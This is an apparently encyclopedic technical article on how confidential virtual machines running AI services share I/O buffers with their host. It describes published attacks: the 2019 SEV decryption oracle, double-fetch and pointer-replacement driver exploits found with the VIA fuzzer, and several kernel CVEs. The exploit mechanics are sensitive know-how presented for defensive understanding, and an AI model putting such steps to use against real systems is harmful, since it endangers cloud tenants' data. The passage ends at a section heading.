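# Side channels and shared I/O buffers in confidential virtual machines running AI workloads

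## Why does a confidential virtual machine need memory that its host can read?

A confidential virtual machine is a rented cloud computer whose memory and processor registers are protected by hardware from access by the company that owns the server. An AI service can use one when it wants to keep its model, or the text users send to it, secret from the cloud provider. But disks, network cards and most graphics processors (GPUs) cannot work on the protected memory, so the machine leaves part of its memory unprotected and sends its disk and network traffic through that part. The provider's software can read or change the data there, and can see when it moves and how much is moved.

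### From an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one

A virtual machine (VM) is an operating system and its programs, together called the guest, running on a share of a physical server. A program called the hypervisor divides the processor and memory among the guests, and other software on the server usually provides each guest's virtual disk and network card. "Host" here means the hypervisor, the server's own operating system and firmware, and the people who administer them.

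The host of an ordinary VM has full access to the guest's memory. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi write in *The VIRTIO Lessons* that a malicious host can read passwords, cryptographic keys and any other data, and that by writing to memory it can crash the guest, raise a process's privileges or run its own code. For years, guest device drivers were therefore written to trust whatever a virtual device returned, because checking it would not have protected the guest from a host that already controlled everything.

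The processor designs AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA change this. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes AMD's design, in which each memory controller contains an encryption engine and each VM gets its own random key when it boots. Data is encrypted before it leaves the processor, so a host that reads the guest's memory sees only ciphertext. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor. Intel's TDX places a small piece of trusted software, the TDX module, between host and guest to do similar work.

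Encryption alone would still let the host overwrite memory with junk, or save ciphertext and put it back later. AMD's white paper introducing SEV-SNP (2020) sets a stricter rule for private memory: a guest that reads a location gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor enforces this with a table that records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page, and only the owner may write to a page.

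The host still starts and stops the guest, decides when it runs and how much memory it gets, and operates its devices.

### Whom the design trusts

AMD's threat model assumes that the server's BIOS, the hypervisor, the host's device drivers, other VMs and all attached devices are malicious and may be working together. The guest's owner has to trust the processor, its firmware and whatever software runs inside the guest. People can adopt this model without thinking that the cloud provider is dishonest. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao justify it by the large amount of host software that an intruder could attack.

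The threat model excludes denial of service. A host can always refuse to run the guest or deprive it of memory and bandwidth, but cloud providers have commercial reasons not to, as *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Side channels are a more awkward exclusion. These are observable effects, such as timing or patterns of memory access, from which an attacker can infer secret data without reading it. AMD's white paper describes optional protection against some of them, but AMD leaves the guest's programmers to defend against attacks through the processor's shared data structures. AMD also does not try to stop the host from identifying a guest's program by its access patterns, on the ground that the data is usually more sensitive than the program's identity. That argument is weaker where the pattern depends on the data, and a language model's running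 time depends partly on the length of its answer. Reshetova and Bilbao, writing for developers of the guest's kernel, count side channels as part of the surface that a host can attack. This is compatible with AMD's position, which concerns what the manufacturer undertakes to prevent. Exclusions still affect how AMD responds to reported attacks. When researchers reported an attack on SEV-SNP that needs physical access to the motherboard, AMD answered in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside the published threat model.

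The owner also needs to check remotely that the host switched the protection on, and attestation makes this possible. On AMD's hardware, the host supplies an initial, unencrypted image of the guest, which must hold no secrets. A separate security processor on the chip computes a hash of that image while loading it. The running guest then creates a key pair and requests a report. The report contains the hash of the image, the firmware versions and a hash of the guest's public key, and the security processor signs it with a key unique to that chip and firmware version. The owner's key server checks the signature and the hashes, and only then sends a secret, typically the key to an encrypted disk, in a form that only this guest can decrypt.

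The launch hash covers only the guest's initial state, so the guest records further measurements as it loads more software, as Misono and colleagues describe. Attestation does not cover what the host later writes to memory that the guest shares with it.

### Private pages, shared pages and why devices need the shared ones

The guest chooses whether each page of memory is private or shared, using one bit in its page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a 1 marks the page as private, while on Intel's TDX, a 1 marks it as shared.

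All of a TDX guest's memory is private when it boots, according to *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* in the Linux kernel documentation. To share a page with the host, the guest sets the shared bit and notifies the host, as Shutemov (2022) describes in *x86/mm/cpa*, a change to the Linux kernel. To make the page private again, the guest clears the bit, notifies the host and then accepts the page. SEV-SNP has an equivalent of acceptance, called validation. AMD's white paper explains that if the host secretly puts a different physical page behind an address the guest already uses, the replacement lacks the validation mark, so the next access raises an exception that alerts the guest to the attack.

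Shared pages have none of these guarantees. The hypervisor fully controls their content, and the Linux kernel documentation advises kernel developers to distrust it as much as they would an ordinary user program's memory.

A guest could avoid sharing memory with its host if devices could use the guest's private pages. A disk controller or network card normally moves data by direct memory access (DMA), reading or writing memory itself while the processor does other work. When an untrusted device tries to write to a private page on SEV-SNP, the hardware translates the address, checks who owns the page and blocks the write. A device that reads the page gets at most ciphertext, because it lacks the guest's key. On TDX, an unauthorised write clears an ownership mark in memory, and the guest's next read of that location stops the guest instead of returning what the device wrote.

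These rules are deliberate, since a device that could read private memory would expose its contents to whoever controls the device. A virtual disk is often a program on the host, so giving it access would give the host access too. The virtual machine therefore needs some shared memory unless the hardware supports trusted I/O, which lets a device that has passed attestation use private memory directly.

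### The bounce buffer

Linux solves the problem by copying data through a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory between a private page and a device. The kernel component that manages these buffers is called SWIOTLB. *DMA and swiotlb*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that SWIOTLB was originally created for devices that could handle only 32-bit addresses and so could not reach all the memory in servers with more than 4 gibibytes (GiB). SWIOTLB gave these devices a buffer at a low address, and the processor copied the data between that buffer and its real location.

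Confidential VMs have a similar problem, because devices cannot reach their data, so kernel developers reused the mechanism. A confidential VM forces all DMA through bounce buffers and shares the pool of buffers with the host before using it. Drivers need no changes, because they already request DMA addresses from the kernel and work the same way whether an address leads to the original data or to a copy. Arm describes the same use of bounce buffers for CCA.

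The pool's limits reflect its old design. At boot, the kernel reserves about 6% of the guest's memory for the pool, up to 1 GiB. It divides the pool into slots of 2 kibibytes (KiB) and limits a single buffer to 256 KiB. On the machine used to test Alibaba's proposed replacement for *swiotlb*, a 1 GiB pool could not serve several disks at once (Yu, 2023). Yu also found that 91.3% of buffer requests on a VM with 8 cores and 32 GiB of memory were for 4 KiB or less.

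An AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, enough to fill more than half a million buffers of the maximum size. The copying also takes processor time. Misono and colleagues measured up to 60% lower throughput in a demanding network benchmark and attributed the overhead to the default bounce-buffer software.

### One disk read and one network send

Guest and host coordinate most of this traffic through virtio, the standard interface for virtual disks and network cards. Its central structure is a request queue in memory that both sides use. In the common "split" form of OASIS's *virtio v1.3*, the queue has three parts. The descriptor table lists buffers, each with an address, a length, flags and a link to the next one. The guest's driver posts requests in the available ring, and the device reports in the used ring which requests it has finished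 and how many bytes it wrote. In a confidential VM, the queue is also in shared pages.

Suppose that an inference program, the software that runs the model, reads a block of the weight file from a virtual disk:

1. The disk driver in the guest prepares a request: a short header with the operation and the position on the disk, space for the data, and a byte for the result.
2. The driver asks the kernel for DMA addresses. SWIOTLB reserves slots in the shared pool, copies the present contents of the guest's buffers into them and returns the addresses of the slots.
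3. The driver writes those addresses and lengths into the descriptor table, posts the request in the available ring and notifies the host.
4. The host reads the request, fetches the block from its storage and writes it into the bounce buffer. It then records completion in the used ring and sends the guest an interrupt.
5. The driver finds the completed request. The processor copies the data from the bounce buffer into the guest's private page, and SWIOTLB frees the slots.
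6. If the guest uses disk encryption, it decrypts the block now, inside private memory.

Step 2 copies the destination page's old contents into shared memory, even though the guest is only about to receive data. They stay there briefly, and whether they are sensitive depends on what the guest did recently. Step 6 matters far more. The processor's memory encryption does not cover the shared page, so the block in the bounce buffer is encrypted only if software encrypted the disk beforehand. The host can read the header and queue entries either way, because it needs them to carry out the request.

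When the service sends a piece of its answer, the data moves in the opposite direction. A program in the guest first encrypts the text in private memory with TLS, the protocol that HTTPS uses for encryption. The kernel adds the network headers, and SWIOTLB copies the finished packet into a bounce buffer. The driver enters the packet's address and length in the transmit queue and notifies the host, which reads the packet and sends it on. Once the host has marked the packet as used, the driver frees the buffer without copying anything back into private memory. For incoming packets, the driver posts empty buffers in a separate receive queue, and the host fills them as data arrives.

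The standard assigns each part of the queue to one writer. For example, a device must never alter the descriptor table. This rule is enough when the guest trusts the device. In a confidential VM, however, the host runs the device and can write to the memory that holds the table, so memory protection does not enforce the rule.

AMD recommends HTTPS for network traffic and full-disk encryption for storage, and Tsirkin and Hajnoczi add an integrity check for the disk. They also name virtual devices that cannot be protected in this way. The host can read the text a guest prints on a virtual serial console and see the picture it sends to a virtual graphics card. A physical GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode does not have this problem, because the guest and GPU encrypt the data they exchange through shared memory.

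### What an AI service moves through these buffers

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The guest reads them from disk or over the network when the service starts and passes them to the GPU. For a company that sells access to a proprietary model, the weights may be the most valuable data on the machine.

The prompt is the text the model receives, which includes the user's question and any instructions and documents the service adds. It normally arrives over the network under TLS. Software in the guest then tokenizes the prompt, splitting it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replacing each with a number from a fixed list. The model works on these numbers.

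A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Many services send every token, or every few tokens, to the user as soon as they are generated. The network card then gets a series of small packets whose timing follows the model's token generation.

The inference program stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. "KV" stands for "keys and values", two kinds of vector that the model computes for each token. The cache grows with the conversation. It is usually kept in GPU memory, but a service may move parts of it to the guest's main memory or to disk when space runs short. The service may also reuse the stored results when a later prompt begins with the same text. The cache should have the same protection as the prompt and the answer because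 it is derived from them.

### Reading, inferring, altering

Reshetova and Bilbao assume that the host fully controls data in transit between the guest and its devices, and name three properties of that data the host can attack. Confidentiality means only authorised parties learn the data. Integrity means nobody has changed the data without authority. Freshness means the data is the current version, not an old but genuine copy.

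A host can break confidentiality by reading content directly or by inferring it from metadata, and these attacks call for different defences. For instance, if a service logs prompts to an unencrypted disk, they pass through the bounce buffer as plain text and the host can read them. Sound encryption prevents this. The metadata includes the addresses, sizes, queue positions, completion signals and timing of a transfer, and most of it remains visible when the payload is encrypted. Experiments are needed to determine how much a host could learn from it about a prompt or an answer.

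A host can also alter data that it cannot read. If it flips bits in an encrypted block of weights, the guest may load the damaged block unless there is an integrity check. Old data is harder to detect than damaged data. If the host keeps a copy of last month's encrypted disk and returns blocks from it, they decrypt correctly, and a checksum stored beside each block also matches because the host has restored that too. To detect this, the guest needs a record of the current version that the host cannot roll back, and Misono and colleagues point to trusted remote services for keeping one.

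## What can the host read directly from the shared buffers?

The host can read everything in the bounce buffer, so data there is secret only if software in the guest encrypted it before copying it in. The rest of the guest's memory stays protected. Arm's *What are bounce buffers?* explains that only data the guest explicitly copies out loses that protection.

The host learns little from the shared buffers about ordinary disk and network traffic, because it runs the virtual disk and network card and already handles the same blocks and packets. An unencrypted disk image is on the host's storage before the guest boots. Shared memory adds a risk when it holds data that the guest never meant to send. On AMD's first confidential VMs, the host could also exploit the copying of data to and from the buffers to read the guest's private memory.

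### Five kinds of data in an AI service

The table assumes an ordinary Linux guest whose owner has not turned on disk encryption.

| Data | What the host can read by default | What hides the content | What the host can still read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights loaded from a virtual disk | The whole file | Disk encryption with a key that only the guest holds | Position and length of each disk request |
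| Weights downloaded over the network | Nothing over HTTPS, the whole file over an unencrypted protocol | TLS that ends inside the guest, plus disk encryption if the guest saves the file | Address of the server, amount of data |
| An arriving prompt | The full text, unless TLS ends inside the guest | TLS that ends inside the guest | Address of the sender, packet sizes and timing |
| A streamed answer | The full text, unless TLS ends inside the guest | TLS that ends inside the guest | Address of the recipient, packet sizes and timing |
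| A log line | The whole line, in a file or on a virtual console | Disk encryption for a file, TLS for a remote log server, nothing for the console | Time and size of each write |

Disk encryption hides the weights from the host only if the guest decrypts the disk. Cloud providers often encrypt stored disks themselves, but a provider that holds the key decrypts each block before passing it to the guest, leaving it in the bounce buffer as plaintext. If the guest handles the encryption and receives the key after attestation, the host handles only ciphertext. Someone running a service on an open-weight model may not mind if the host reads the weights, but a disk that also holds prompts or logs still needs encryption.

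Searching this traffic as it passes is practical. In *Exploiting Unprotected I/O Operations in AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a malicious hypervisor search the bounce buffer during disk transfers for a 32-byte pattern from the guest's SSH login program. The hypervisor found the program without false matches, and by changing five bytes it made the guest accept a login without the password in all three trials. The monitoring slowed disk writes by 11.8% and reads by 7.9%. The test disk was unencrypted, against AMD's advice, and they presented the login bypass as a proof of concept. They didn't try to copy a model, but a host that can pick one program out of a stream of disk blocks can also save a whole weight file from it.

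If the guest downloads model weights over HTTPS and then saves them to an unencrypted disk, the host can read them during the save, because the decrypted weights pass through the bounce buffer. The host can also read any private memory that the guest swaps to that disk and any part of the KV cache that the service stores there.

Whether the host can read prompts and answers depends largely on where TLS ends. Many web services end it at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over several servers. If the cloud provider runs the load balancer, the provider's software decrypts every prompt before it reaches the confidential VM. Ending TLS inside the guest prevents this, as long as the host can't get the guest's TLS key. If a web server loads its private key from an unencrypted disk, the key passes through the bounce buffer, where the host can read it and then impersonate the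 service. A guest can avoid this by creating the key in private memory and tying it to the guest's attestation report.

Li and colleagues point out that a host can read and forge the IP addresses and port numbers in packet headers, even when the traffic uses TLS or a virtual private network. The host can therefore see which address a prompt came from, unless the user connects through a relay.

Logs are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as part of the service's traffic. An inference program may write a prompt into an error message, which the guest may then store on disk, print on a console or send to a log server. If the provider runs the log server, TLS protects the message only until it reaches the provider. Virtual consoles are not encrypted. Li and colleagues point out that with the graphical consoles Linux hosts usually provide, the host also learns the administrator's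 keystrokes and mouse clicks. This exposes any password the administrator types there.

### Old data in reused buffers

After each transfer, SWIOTLB returns the slots to the pool, and a later transfer reuses them. Linux doesn't wipe them in between, which caused a leak that kernel developers fixed in 2022.

Older kernels leaked data from earlier transfers when a device returned less data than a program had made room for. The kernel reserved slots for the reply without overwriting their old contents, because the device was expected to fill them. When the request finished, the kernel copied the slots back in full, including any old data still there. OSV's *CVE-2022-48853* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the test that exposed the leak. The test sent a virtual disk a command that returns no data, along with a 524,288-byte buffer of zeros, and some of the bytes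 came back nonzero. The leak occurs only when the kernel uses bounce buffers, which virtio requires on AMD SEV and on IBM's equivalent for mainframes.

The old data went to a program inside the guest, and the host gained nothing from it. Arch Linux's *CVE-2022-0854 log* describes the flaw as letting a local user read random kernel memory. It would have mattered most in a guest running programs for several customers, where one customer's program might have read fragments of another's files. Disk encryption and TLS limit the damage here too, because the leftover data is then mostly ciphertext.

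Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0854 kernel* (2022) rates the flaw as medium and gives Linux 5.17-rc8 as the fixed version. OSV's entry covers a later change that reinstated part of a reworked fix, and it lists the first fixed releases as 5.17.2, 5.15.33 and 5.10.118 in their respective series. OSV's versions are the ones to use when checking a guest image.

Before the device uses a slot in the shared buffer, the kernel copies the program's original buffer into it, so that any part the device doesn't write comes back unchanged. As a result, even a disk read briefly exposes the destination's old contents to the host, and these might include part of a recent prompt. OSV mentions letting a driver skip the copy when the device is known to overwrite the whole buffer, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, the copy always happens. This exposure follows from the documented behaviour, but it isn't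 a demonstrated attack. Setting Linux to clear memory whenever it allocates it should remove most of these old contents.

The host can also read old data in the pool directly. Every buffer takes at least one 2 KiB slot of its own, so a 200-byte packet leaves most of its slot untouched, and SWIOTLB doesn't initialise the padding it sometimes adds around a buffer. A host that has been malicious all along learns nothing new from this, because it could have copied the data during the original transfer, but an intruder who takes over the host later might find something useful.

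### Neighbouring data and pages that stay shared

A guest can share memory with the host only in whole pages. If it shared a 4 KiB page to send 200 bytes, the host could also read the other 3,896 bytes. SWIOTLB avoids this by copying the 200 bytes into a shared pool used only for transfers. Linux does the same on ordinary computers with untrusted devices, where the hardware also grants access in fixed units and a small buffer may share its unit with unrelated kernel data.

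Some kernel code shares pages directly instead of through the pool, which makes page size important. Arm servers can run a host that manages memory in 64 KiB units and a guest that uses 4 KiB pages. In *coco*, a proposed set of changes to the Linux kernel, Kumar K.V (2026) calls it unsafe to share only 4 KiB of such a unit, because the host may make all 64 KiB available to one of its own programs and the kernel can't guarantee that the program will stay within the shared part.

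On the evidence so far, the result is a crash rather than a leak. Discussing an earlier version in *arm64*, Poulose (2025) explained that Arm's hardware checks accesses in 4 KiB units, whatever page size the host uses. A host program that accesses the private 60 KiB causes a fault, which can crash the host's kernel. In some configurations the failure comes earlier. Kumar K.V reported in March 2026 that a host using 64 KiB pages rejects a request to convert a smaller range. The proposed changes would make the guest query the host's unit size and round its shared buffers, including the SWIOTLB pool, up to it.

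A more serious problem arises when the guest and the host disagree about whether a page is shared. The guest needs the host's cooperation to change a page's status. On Intel TDX, a malicious host can make the change fail so that the guest's kernel gets an error but the page ends up shared, according to *CVE-2024-35939 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. This can happen whether the guest is trying to share a page or make a shared page private again. Part of Linux's DMA code handled the error as if nothing had changed and returned the page to the general memory allocator. The allocator could then give the page to any part of the system, which might store private data where the host can read it.

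The guest has no good way to recover such a page, because it would need help from the host, which has just refused it. Kernel developers therefore decided that the kernel should never use the page again, which loses a little memory. In the patch's title, "leaking" pages means failing to free them. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-35939 kernel* (2024) rates the flaw as low severity and lists Linux 6.1.86, 6.6.27, 6.8.6 and 6.9 as fixed.

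Linux's driver for TDX guests had the same mistake as the DMA code, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-57793*. Red Hat rates its severity 5.5 out of 10 with no impact on confidentiality, although it also warns that a host could read confidential memory. NVD also gives it 5.5 but rates the impact on confidentiality as high, while the organisation that assigns CVE numbers gives it 9.3. None of these entries reports an attack that recovered real data. A host can force the failure, but it doesn't control what the guest writes to the page afterwards, so getting a prompt or a key this way would probably take many attempts.

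### The 2019 attack on AMD SEV

SEV, AMD's first confidential VM technology, encrypted the guest's memory but did not stop the host from overwriting it. Li and colleagues showed in the same 2019 paper that a host could use this gap and the bounce buffer to decrypt any part of the guest's memory. The attack used the guest's routine copying as a decryption oracle, which decrypts data the attacker chooses without revealing the key.

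The attack exploited the way a guest sends network packets. The guest's kernel copies each packet from a private buffer to the bounce buffer, and the processor decrypts the packet during the copy, as it does whenever the guest reads private memory. Just before the copy, the host replaced part of the encrypted packet with ciphertext from elsewhere in the guest's memory. The guest then decrypted that ciphertext and wrote the plaintext to the bounce buffer, where the host could read it.

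One detail of the encryption should have prevented this. SEV encrypted memory in blocks of 16 bytes and mixed each block *m* with a value *T(a)* that depended on its physical address *a*, so the stored ciphertext was

*c = E(m ⊕ T(a))*

Here *E* is encryption with the guest's key and ⊕ is XOR, a bitwise operation that cancels itself out when applied twice. A block that the host had moved to address *b* decrypted to

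*d = m ⊕ T(a) ⊕ T(b)*

This looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know *T*. But every VM on the machine used the same constants to calculate *T*, and an attacker could work them out. XORing *d* with *T(a)* and *T(b)* gives back *m*.

The host also had to find the private buffer, whose address the guest never reveals. It temporarily blocked the guest's access to its own memory pages and recorded the order in which the guest tried to access them. Li and colleagues tested this on a server with an AMD EPYC 7251 processor while a remote user typed ten keystrokes a second into an SSH session. Over 20 rounds, 95.6% of the host's guesses were right on average, and it found the correct buffer for 84.7% of the packets. AMD's researchers told them that the next version of SEV would hide part of the address from the host. Without that part, the figures fell only to 90% and 73%.

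SSH's encryption did not prevent the attack, because the host overwrote predictable bytes in the packet header and repaired the header before sending the packet on. The user received normal replies. The server's average response time rose from 2.5 milliseconds to between 7 and 8, which is hard to notice when the network adds 40 milliseconds or more. An earlier attack, SEVered, had made a guest's web server send out the wrong pages of memory, but the attacker had to keep requesting files. Li and colleagues could use traffic that the guest was already producing.

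Decrypting one 4 KiB page took about 300 packets and 40 seconds, or half that when the host replaced two blocks in each packet. At 40 seconds a page, decrypting the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than 40 years. A busy AI service sends far more than ten packets a second, which would speed up the attack, but it would still be quicker to decrypt the disk key. The 32-byte key fills only two blocks, and under SEV the host knew where to look, because the command that delivers the key to the guest includes the key's address. With the key, the host could decrypt the entire disk, so disk encryption protects the weights only as long as the processor keeps the key secret.

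Li and colleagues also describe the reverse process, an encryption oracle. When a packet arrives, the guest copies it from the bounce buffer into private memory, and the processor encrypts it with the guest's key. A host that chooses the packet's content gets a valid encryption of that content, which it can write elsewhere in the guest's memory to plant code or data. It can also use the encrypted content to check a guess about what another block contains. The paper's measurements cover only decryption.

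Under SEV-SNP, only the owner of a private page may write to it, so the host can no longer swap ciphertext into the packet buffer or plant the output of the encryption oracle. The host can still check guesses by comparing ciphertext, because AMD's design lets the hypervisor read private pages in encrypted form without an ownership check. AMD's researchers told Li and colleagues that future processors would address this by adding to *T* a random value that changes at every restart.

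The ownership rule works only if the table that records the owners is correct. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed on three generations of AMD processors, including the then-current Zen 5, that a malicious hypervisor could write to this table while the system was setting it up. Corrupting one entry was enough to defeat all of SEV-SNP's guarantees.

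## Can the host compromise the guest by sending malformed device data?

The host can compromise the guest by sending malformed device data if a guest driver has a flaw that the data can trigger. The processor stops the host from writing to private memory, but the guest's drivers write there using lengths, addresses and request numbers that the host can change. A driver that accepts a bad value may overwrite the guest kernel's memory or run code that the host chose. Researchers demonstrated both in 2021 on a guest protected by SEV-ES, the version of AMD's technology between SEV and SEV-SNP.

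### Why drivers became a target

Linux developers wrote most drivers on the assumption that the device follows its specification, which is reasonable for a physical network card. In a confidential VM, however, the host acts as the device, so it chooses the values the driver reads from the device's registers and queues and decides when to send interrupts. Reshetova and Bilbao list malformed input among the threats to a guest, because code that doesn't handle it safely can give the host control of the guest's kernel.

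The host also has advantages over someone who plugs a rogue device into a laptop. *VIA* (Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the host can attach any virtual device the guest's kernel supports, either at boot or later. A flaw in a driver therefore matters even if the AI service never uses that driver. The host can also pause the guest at a chosen moment and combine flaws in several drivers. Crashes are outside the threat model, so the dangerous flaws are those that let the host read or change private memory.

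Some harmful input is well formed. Reshetova and Bilbao mention a host that gives the guest a false time or feeds chosen values to its random number generator. The host can also attack through setup data, because many cloud images accept an SSH key or a root password from the host when they first start. In the discussion of Reshetova's *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing* (2023), Daniel Berrangé of Red Hat pointed out that the host could substitute its own SSH key and log in. Checking the format of the data would not catch this, so the guest has to get such settings from a source it can authenticate.

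### Bad lengths, exposed pointers and double fetches

The simplest flaw is a driver that doesn't check the numbers a device reports. If the driver uses a virtio device's byte count to copy data into a private buffer that is too small, the excess overwrites whatever the kernel stored after the buffer. The number that identifies the finished request is just as risky, because the driver uses it as a table index. If the index is beyond the end of the table, the driver treats unrelated memory as an entry.

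A driver needs to find its own record of a request when the device finishes it, and some drivers did this by writing the record's private memory address into the shared queue. The host can replace that address with a different one. The host can also learn where the kernel keeps its data just by reading the address, and Linux normally randomises that location at boot to make attacks harder.

A double fetch defeats a check that the driver does make. Suppose a driver has a private buffer of 2,048 bytes, and the length of the incoming data is in shared memory:

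1. The host writes a length of 1,500.
2. The driver reads the length, compares it with 2,048 and accepts it.
3. The host changes the length to 6,144.
4. The driver reads the length again to find out how much to copy. It copies 6,144 bytes, and the last 4,096 of them land outside the buffer.

Steps 2 and 4 may be only a few instructions apart. That would make the timing difficult for most attackers, but the host can pause the guest between them.

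The driver can prevent this by reading the length once into a private variable, then using that variable for both the check and the copy. If the host changes the length to 6,144 after the read, the driver still copies 1,500 bytes, and if the host changes it before the read, the check rejects it. The read has to come before the check, because the host could change the length between the two. Programmers also have to stop the compiler from turning one read in the source code into two in the compiled program.

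SWIOTLB makes private copies of packets and disk blocks, but drivers read the request queues directly in shared memory. Drivers therefore also need to make private copies of the lengths, request numbers and addresses in those queues.

### How VIA looked for these flaws

VIA is a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of automatically altered input and watches for errors. It runs Linux kernel code as an ordinary program, without a virtual machine, and loads one driver at a time. A simulated device presents the identifier the driver expects and returns the next bytes of the test input whenever the driver reads from it. VIA records which parts of the driver ran and uses this to choose inputs that might reach new parts.

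Drivers read shared queues like any other memory, without calling a kernel function that VIA could intercept. Hetzelt and colleagues therefore adapted a memory-error detector to catch these reads and supply a new value each time, which simulates a host changing a value between two reads. VIA also sends an interrupt whenever the driver is waiting for one, and it skips delays meant for real hardware. It averaged 570 tests per second. Agamotto, an earlier fuzzer that runs a full virtual machine, averaged about one per second or fewer on most of the drivers in the comparison.

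Between November 2020 and February 2021, Hetzelt and colleagues used VIA to test 22 drivers from a pre-release version of Linux 5.10. Nineteen were for devices that QEMU, a widely used hardware emulator, can present to a guest. The other three were for the network card, disk and security chip in Google's confidential VMs. VIA found 50 bugs in 20 of the 22 drivers.

| Kind of bug found by Hetzelt and colleagues | Number | Main danger |
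| --- | --- | --- |
| Access beyond the end of a buffer or table | 14 | Leaked or corrupted private memory |
| Access to an invalid address | 10 | Crash |
| Memory used after being freed, or freed twice | 8 | Leaked or corrupted private memory |
| Kernel pointer stored in shared memory | 5 | Leaked or corrupted private memory |
| Unlimited memory allocation | 5 | Guest runs out of memory |
| Failed internal check | 4 | Crash |
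| Miscellaneous | 3 | Mostly loss of availability |
| Deadlock | 1 | Hang |

In total, 27 of the bugs could leak or corrupt private memory. Missing checks on lengths and table positions caused the two largest groups.

The study probably undercounts the bugs. One of the two drivers in which VIA found none was *ne2k-pci*, for an old type of network card, and VIA reached only 1% of its code in a basic test. The highest coverage in that test was 25%, for the disk driver in Google's VMs. VIA is also poor at finding bugs that depend on one kernel thread interrupting another. On the other hand, the researchers removed checksum tests from three drivers by hand to get further into the code, and they confirmed each bug by reading the source. The count describes Linux as it was in early 2021, before developers fixed many of these problems.

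### From a bug to code running in the guest

Hetzelt and colleagues built three exploits against a guest running Linux 5.10.8 under SEV-ES. The attacker in each case controlled only QEMU.

The first attack used the driver for *vmxnet3*, VMware's virtual network card. For each incoming packet, the driver kept a record in private memory but stored the record's address in a table that the host could change. The record contained the address of a function that the kernel calls when it discards the packet. The host replaced the record's address with that of a fake record in shared memory, so the kernel called a function the host had chosen. Three other network drivers had similar weaknesses.

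The second attack exploited a bug in the virtio network driver. When the host reported a maximum packet size that was too small, the driver abandoned its setup and freed its memory but reported no error. The host used another virtual network card to fill the freed memory with its own data. The host then removed the first card, which made the kernel use that data as if it were the original record.

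The third went through SWIOTLB itself. After a transfer, the virtio driver called SWIOTLB to copy data back, passing it the buffer's address and length from the descriptor table, which the host could change. SWIOTLB didn't check the length, so a host could write data of its choice past the end of a private buffer. Every virtio driver in Linux relied on this code.

The researchers turned off kernel address randomisation for these tests, though they note that a host could recover the addresses from leaked pointers. They had no officially supported SEV-SNP or TDX hardware, so they argued, without testing it, that the attacks would also work on those platforms. Their argument is convincing because in these attacks the guest's own code writes to private memory, which SEV-SNP and TDX allow. An attacker also needs to know where the relevant records are, and under SEV-SNP the host can still look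 for them by checking for changes in the encrypted memory.

An attack that runs code in the guest's kernel would defeat most of an AI service's protection at once. The processor treats that code as part of the guest and decrypts any private memory the code reads. This includes prompts after TLS decryption, answers before encryption, keys, and weights that the guest has not yet encrypted for the GPU. The code could copy all of this to a page shared with the host at close to memory speed, unlike the slow 2019 attack on SEV. At 10 gigabytes per second, copying 140 gigabytes of weights would take 14 seconds.

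Launch attestation would not reveal the intrusion, because the exploit changes the guest only after launch. Hetzelt and colleagues did not try to steal a model or a prompt. But once the host's code controls the guest kernel, no hardware barrier protects the data in the guest's private memory from it.

### Fixing the SWIOTLB flaw

Hetzelt reported the SWIOTLB problem to kernel developers in December 2020. In the discussion that followed (Tsirkin, 2020, *swiotlb/virtio*), Konrad Rzeszutek Wilk thought it would be fairly simple to check that an address belonged to the bounce-buffer pool. Jason Wang doubted that this would cover every case, since a host could change the address and length at any time to imitate a valid transfer. He wanted to make the descriptor table read-only for the device, but Linux's DMA interface couldn't do this, and Tsirkin added that memory encryption couldn't either.

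Wang's objection is another instance of the double-fetch problem. In addition, an address within the pool might still belong to a different transfer. Developers responded with two patches. One makes SWIOTLB validate the size of a copy. The other stores each buffer's address and length in the virtio driver's private records, so the driver no longer has to read them back from the shared table. A similar patch removed the exposed pointers from the *vmxnet3* driver's shared memory.

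By the time Hetzelt and colleagues published, developers had fixed or were fixing nine of the 50 bugs. The researchers had also contacted AMD, Intel and Google. They were advised to make the bugs public because Linux's threat model did not yet include malicious virtual devices.

### A double fetch in the attestation driver

This mistake has appeared even in code written for confidential VMs. A guest on SEV-SNP uses the *sev-guest* driver to request attestation reports from AMD's security processor, as well as keys for protecting its disk key. The host carries the messages through shared memory. The guest and the security processor encrypt the messages and number them so that the guest can detect an old reply.

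The sev-guest driver originally encrypted and decrypted messages directly in shared memory. Glaze (2023), in *virt/coco/sev-guest*, warned that this could leak information and let the host tamper with a message. With Glaze's fix, the driver encrypts each request in private memory before copying it to shared memory, and copies each reply into private memory before checking or decrypting it.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-53769* (2025) describes two ways a host could have exploited the old design. The driver checked that the reply's number was one higher than the request's, but both numbers were in shared memory. The host could change them to pass the check and return an old reply, possibly an outdated attestation report. A key server that requires a new random number in every report should still reject the old one, but some servers may not require this.

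The other attack exploits a double fetch, in which the driver checked the size of a reply and then read the size again before decrypting. A host could increase the size between the two reads, making the driver write up to about 64 kilobytes beyond the end of a buffer, which in one case held only 80 bytes. The same change would pass neighbouring private memory through the encryption routine. According to MITRE's record, the host would always be able to change the size in time, because it can stop the guest between instructions or change the value from another processor core.

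The flaw affects Linux from version 5.19, with fixes in 6.1.28, 6.2.15, 6.3.2 and 6.4. It received its CVE number in December 2025, more than two years after the fix. The CVE record, updated in August 2026, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2023-53769 kernel* (2025) rates it low. The high score is based on the hypervisor being the attacker, which is the right assumption for a confidential VM. The record describes what a host could do but doesn't report any actual attacks.

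### The argument over Linux's threat model

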